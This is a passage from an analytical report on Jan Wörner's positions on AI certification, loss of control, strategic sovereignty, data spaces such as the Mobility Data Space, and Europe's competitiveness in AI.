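AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and can operate other software, make this harder still. Their behaviour depends on the tools and instructions they receive, and it can change whenever the provider updates the underlying model. Under the MISSION KI standard, a result becomes invalid if the system's purpose changes, someone modifies it significantly or outside conditions change materially. These rules are sensible, but a certificate for a frequently updated agent might become invalid soon after it is issued.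 A company that builds its product on another company's model may not know exactly what has changed.

Defenders of certification can reasonably reply that testers should certify the application and leave the model to other rules. Wörner spoke of certifying "AI applications". If a company uses a language model only to sort CVs, the purpose is fixed, and a tester can check the product for discrimination without understanding everything else the model could do. Where products change often, testers can also examine the company's procedures for testing updates. The platform's white paper covers the quality of products and processes, and the only harmonised standard published by October 2026 is about quality management.

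This reply works for most of the uses that Wörner and the other speakers discussed. It works less well for a general assistant or an agent whose user chooses the task, because there is no narrower application to certify. The EU has not solved this problem. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and it refers providers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry the presumption of compliance that harmonised standards do.

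Wörner's judgement at Tutzing that the risks were manageable also came from a discussion that used discrimination as its main example. Certification does little against the automated cyberattacks that the steering committee discussed in June 2026, because attackers will not submit their agents for testing.

### Loss of control and a pause in development

No statement by Wörner was found on whether humans could lose control of advanced AI or whether developers should pause. He had an obvious occasion to comment in March 2023, shortly after his evening on ChatGPT, when an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and experts in Germany argued about it publicly. His plea at Tutzing for "realistic scenarios" may suggest that he doubted catastrophic ones, but he did not name any scenario he considered unrealistic.

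Urs Gasser, a professor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), did respond to the letter. In an interview with TUM (2023), he rejected a pause, which he thought impossible to enforce worldwide, and called for comprehensive risk management. But he agreed with the letter's claim that probably nobody knows how to train extremely powerful AI systems so that they are always reliable, honest and harmless. This is also a problem for certification, because an independent body can't confirm that a developer has followed good practice if nobody knows what good practice is.

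## What did Wörner mean by sovereignty, and how was Europe to compete in AI?

Wörner wanted Germany and the EU to reach what he called strategic sovereignty, the ability to act for themselves without trying to be self-sufficient. In AI, he hoped companies would share data on fair terms and so turn Europe's strong research into products faster. This could work for industrial AI, but data sharing does little about Europe's shortage of computing power, capital and leading general-purpose models.

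### A response to the war in Ukraine

The idea goes back to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Eight days after it began, Wörner signed a statement on behalf of acatech's Executive Board, together with Karl-Heinz Streibich and Manfred Rauhmeier, the academy's managing director. In it, acatech (2022) warned that dependence on individual countries in critical areas can endanger the whole system, and called for "security, resilience and sustainability – not national egocentrism". The board listed tasks in energy, supply chains, climate and defence. It also mentioned chip production and stressed the importance of data spaces, which are infrastructures with common rules for sharing data, but it did not mention AI.

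Wörner developed the idea later that year with the economist Christoph M. Schmidt and two other co-authors in *Sicherheit, Resilienz und Nachhaltigkeit* (2022). Drawing on earlier acatech projects and interviews with experts from science and industry, they argued that peace and prosperity rest on strategic sovereignty combined with international cooperation, not on national self-interest and complete self-sufficiency. Wörner and his fellow board members applied this argument to research in the foreword to acatech's *Annual Report 2022*. They asked research institutions to review their "civilian clauses", which allow only civilian research, because "peace must also be defended".

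Wörner did not coin the term. Von Ondarza and Overhaus, at the Berlin think tank SWP, applied it mainly to defence in *Strategische Souveränität neu denken* (2022). They argued that the EU was growing more dependent on American protection while America's long-term reliability was in doubt, so strategic sovereignty had to include collective defence in close cooperation with NATO. Wörner used the term more broadly and put sustainability on the same level as security.

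It is less clear what should happen when the aims conflict. A large AI data centre in Germany, for example, would make companies less dependent on foreign computing but would use a lot of electricity. A government could not decide whether to build it just by following a rule to strengthen resilience and sustainability equally. In the foreword to its report for 2023, acatech acknowledged that Germany had clear conflicts between its goals and needed priorities for climate protection, competitiveness, resilience and security. That seems right, but setting priorities means no longer treating all the aims as equal.

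### From research to products

In his foreword to the 2022 progress report of Plattform Lernende Systeme, Wörner wrote that AI could strengthen strategic sovereignty in several areas while also supporting the shift to sustainability. He saw potential in medicine, transport, energy and the circular economy, but did not explain how AI would make Germany or the EU more sovereign.

He was more specific in November 2023, when the digital minister, Volker Wissing, launched the initiative later called MISSION KI. Wörner's statement in the launch announcement, idw's *Wissing startet Initiative für KI-Innovationen „Made in Germany“*, is only a few sentences long. It amounts to this argument:

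1. Europe has strong research, a varied industry and well-trained people with many ideas.
2. It needs to become faster at applying new technology and scaling up new business models.
3. Data spaces provide the infrastructure for a fair exchange of data.
4. On that basis, companies and researchers can trust one another and cooperate.
5. Trust and cooperation speed up application and scaling.

The first two points are well supported. In the same announcement, the ministry counted Germany among the leaders in basic AI research but conceded that successful AI products mostly came from large American companies. The last step is much less certain because it assumes that a lack of data and cooperation is what holds companies back. A start-up that has good data but can't raise money gains little from a data space. The initiative partly allowed for this, since it also worked on testing standards and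 support for AI companies. Wörner was speaking at the launch of a data initiative, so it would be unfair to read his statement as a complete industrial policy.

Scholz's Future Council dealt with the same gap between research and business. At its fifth meeting, members discussed how scientists could both do top research and commercialise their findings, according to the government's website. An office at acatech prepared the content of the meetings, although acatech names the Chancellery and the government's press office as the contacts for the council's topics. The academy therefore had some influence on what the council heard, including about generative AI. There is no public record of what Wörner himself contributed.

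### How the Mobility Data Space works

At the 2023 launch, Rauhmeier called the Mobility Data Space a blueprint for other data spaces. acatech set up this online marketplace for transport data with federal money, and a non-profit company took over its operation in early 2022. According to acatech, the company's partners are several large transport companies, three German states and acatech itself, so Wörner was recommending an approach in which his academy had a direct stake.

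The data stays with the organisation that provides it. Földi (2025), in *Öffentliche Dateninfrastrukturen im Mobilitätssektor*, describes the rules and the technology, which work roughly as follows:

1. An organisation becomes a member, pays a fee and accepts the common rules.
2. It describes its data in a shared catalogue and sets conditions, such as who may use the data, for what purpose and at what price.
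3. Another member finds the description, and the two agree on terms.
4. Programs called connectors transfer the data between the two members' systems, so there is no central store.

One of Földi's examples is Bridgestone's mobility business, which offers data on traffic flows, dangerous driving events and the charging of electric cars. A city could use the data on dangerous driving to find junctions that need rebuilding. Such data is commercially sensitive, so a company is unlikely to put it on Mobilithek, the federal portal for open transport data. But the company may well share the data if it can choose who receives it and charge for it.

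This makes Wörner's step from fair exchange to trust plausible. It is harder to show that trust then leads to faster business. A marketplace becomes more useful with every new member, but the first members find little in the catalogue and have little reason to stay. Földi warns that data platforms do not automatically produce lively data ecosystems. He analysed documents, some written by the operators, and did not measure the platforms' effects.

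The Mobility Data Space had political support from the start. In a speech in Prague in August 2022, Scholz called for connecting it with all of Europe. acatech was to coordinate a three-year EU project to test a European version in nine cities and regions.

Commercial uptake seems to have been slower. In February 2026, about four years after the non-profit company took over, Bosch was adding its first data products, including road hazard warnings (Transport Journal, 2026). The same month, the data space signed a cooperation agreement with Data for Road Safety, a European initiative (ERTICO, 2026). Bosch is an important participant, but neither announcement shows how much data members exchange or whether they have built successful products with it. The federal transport ministry was still funding the data space, so membership fees probably did not cover its costs.

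The law can also discourage sharing. Bitkom (2025) complains that EU rules on batteries, vehicle approval and renewable energy, along with the Data Act, create separate duties to hand over data to authorities, users or third parties, leaving companies with considerable legal uncertainty. Bitkom has an interest in fewer duties because it represents companies that must comply. Even so, a company that is unsure what it must share by law may hesitate to share more voluntarily.

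### Technological sovereignty

The platform's other co-chairs wrote about the narrower aim of technological sovereignty. Rat für technologische Souveränität (2025), a council that advises the research ministry, defines it as the ability to guarantee access at all times to the key technologies a society needs. The council also includes control of those technologies, from research to manufacturing and use. Access and control are very different demands for AI, because a German company can get access to an American language model through an ordinary contract without controlling the model or the chips that run it.

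Bettina Stark-Watzinger, then research minister, wanted less control than that. In her foreword to the 2022 progress report, printed next to Wörner's, she compared dependence on foreign AI with dependence on gas and oil, which had become critical after Russia's attack. She wanted technological sovereignty in AI but explicitly not autarky, and said Germany should shape the technology as an equal with its international partners. This is close to Wörner's position, and neither said which parts of AI Germany must be able to build for itself.

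Eckert came closer to an answer in Plattform Lernende Systeme's 2025 report, where she called for domain-specific AI. She saw it as a way to extend Germany's technological sovereignty, and wanted the country to consider the whole AI ecosystem, including hardware and data. Wörner's launch statement had covered data but not hardware.

Stark-Watzinger was describing a relationship with other countries, and Eckert where to invest. A government can do both and may have to, because if Germany specialises, it will still need general-purpose models and chips from abroad, and therefore reliable partners.

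Wörner spoke about international partnership at acatech's gala in Berlin on 10 October 2023. acatech's *Isolationism, as we should have learned by now, creates stasis* (2023) quotes him as saying, "Competition is a driver; cooperation is an enabler." He added that both were necessary, and that science had to build bridges even in difficult geopolitical situations. But he did not say how to treat a partner that is also the main competitor, as the United States is for Europe in AI.

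In acatech's account, it was the federal president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who spoke about AI that evening. He wanted regulation that leaves room for innovation but gives equal weight to the risks for liberal democracies. He also endorsed the goal of strategic sovereignty and said Germany was closer to it in some technologies than in others. Marion Merklein, a manufacturing researcher and member of the council on technological sovereignty, thought the most important requirement was educated people who are open to technology.

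### Computing power, capital and models

Sharing data does not supply chips, money or leading models, and for general-purpose models this seems a valid objection to Wörner's strategy. Ute Schmid, a computer scientist in Bamberg, explained in the platform's 2022 report how developers had made such models possible. Earlier systems needed examples that people had sorted by hand, and these were scarce. The new models could learn from the almost unlimited text, images and video that already existed, and developers had found ways to train models with several hundred billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) on very powerful computers. Data from German carmakers would not have made up for a lack of such computers.

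Tresp said in an interview for the platform's 2025 report that researchers need high-performance graphics processors to keep up with the best in the world, and that start-ups need easier access to venture capital. Germany also loses many well-trained graduates to Zurich, London and North America, where they find better careers and research conditions. Private AI investment was still lagging in June 2026.

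The 2024 Forschungsgipfel, a German research summit, proposed a more direct remedy. Its recommendations include support for building foundation models, the large general models on which developers base many applications. Europe should pool its capital and talent for this instead of running separate national projects. The summit's reasons were political as well as economic, because AI will influence public debate and a democracy should not have to rely entirely on models from elsewhere. Data spaces might supply some of the training material, but someone would still have to pay for the computers. Wörner's 2023 statement does not address that need, though the German government's later plan for an AI gigafactory does.

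### The case for industrial AI

Others reply that Europe's best chance is in industrial uses. Tresp thought Germany could take a leading role there because of its mechanical engineering, car technology and manufacturing. Das Progressive Zentrum (2026), a Berlin think tank, makes a similar case for Europe as a whole, arguing that strategic innovation policy can turn industrial strengths into resilience and leverage.

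Data sharing is much more useful here, because AI developers can't collect most factory data from the public web. Suppose a type of bearing fails twice a year at each of 20 manufacturers. No single company has enough cases to train a model that predicts the failure, but together they have 40 a year. Wörner's argument works best in situations like this, where competitors need each other's data but will probably pool it only if each can control who uses its records.

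Large language models are also not the obvious choice for some industrial tasks. Tresp said in 2025 that conventional or hybrid systems still led in time-critical control, and that logic-based AI was better suited to checking railway signalling, where an invented answer would be unacceptable. General-purpose models have improved greatly since then, so this advantage may not last.

Industrial AI would not make Europe independent either. A machine builder that bases its maintenance software on an American model owns valuable data but still depends on the provider's prices and terms. A data space also gives control to the individual company rather than to Europe. The Mobility Data Space is open to international members, and a data provider that can choose its customers could sell to a foreign AI company as easily as to a German start-up. That fits Wörner's belief in cooperation, but it means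 European companies will benefit most from shared data only if they have the money and computing power to use it as well as their competitors do.
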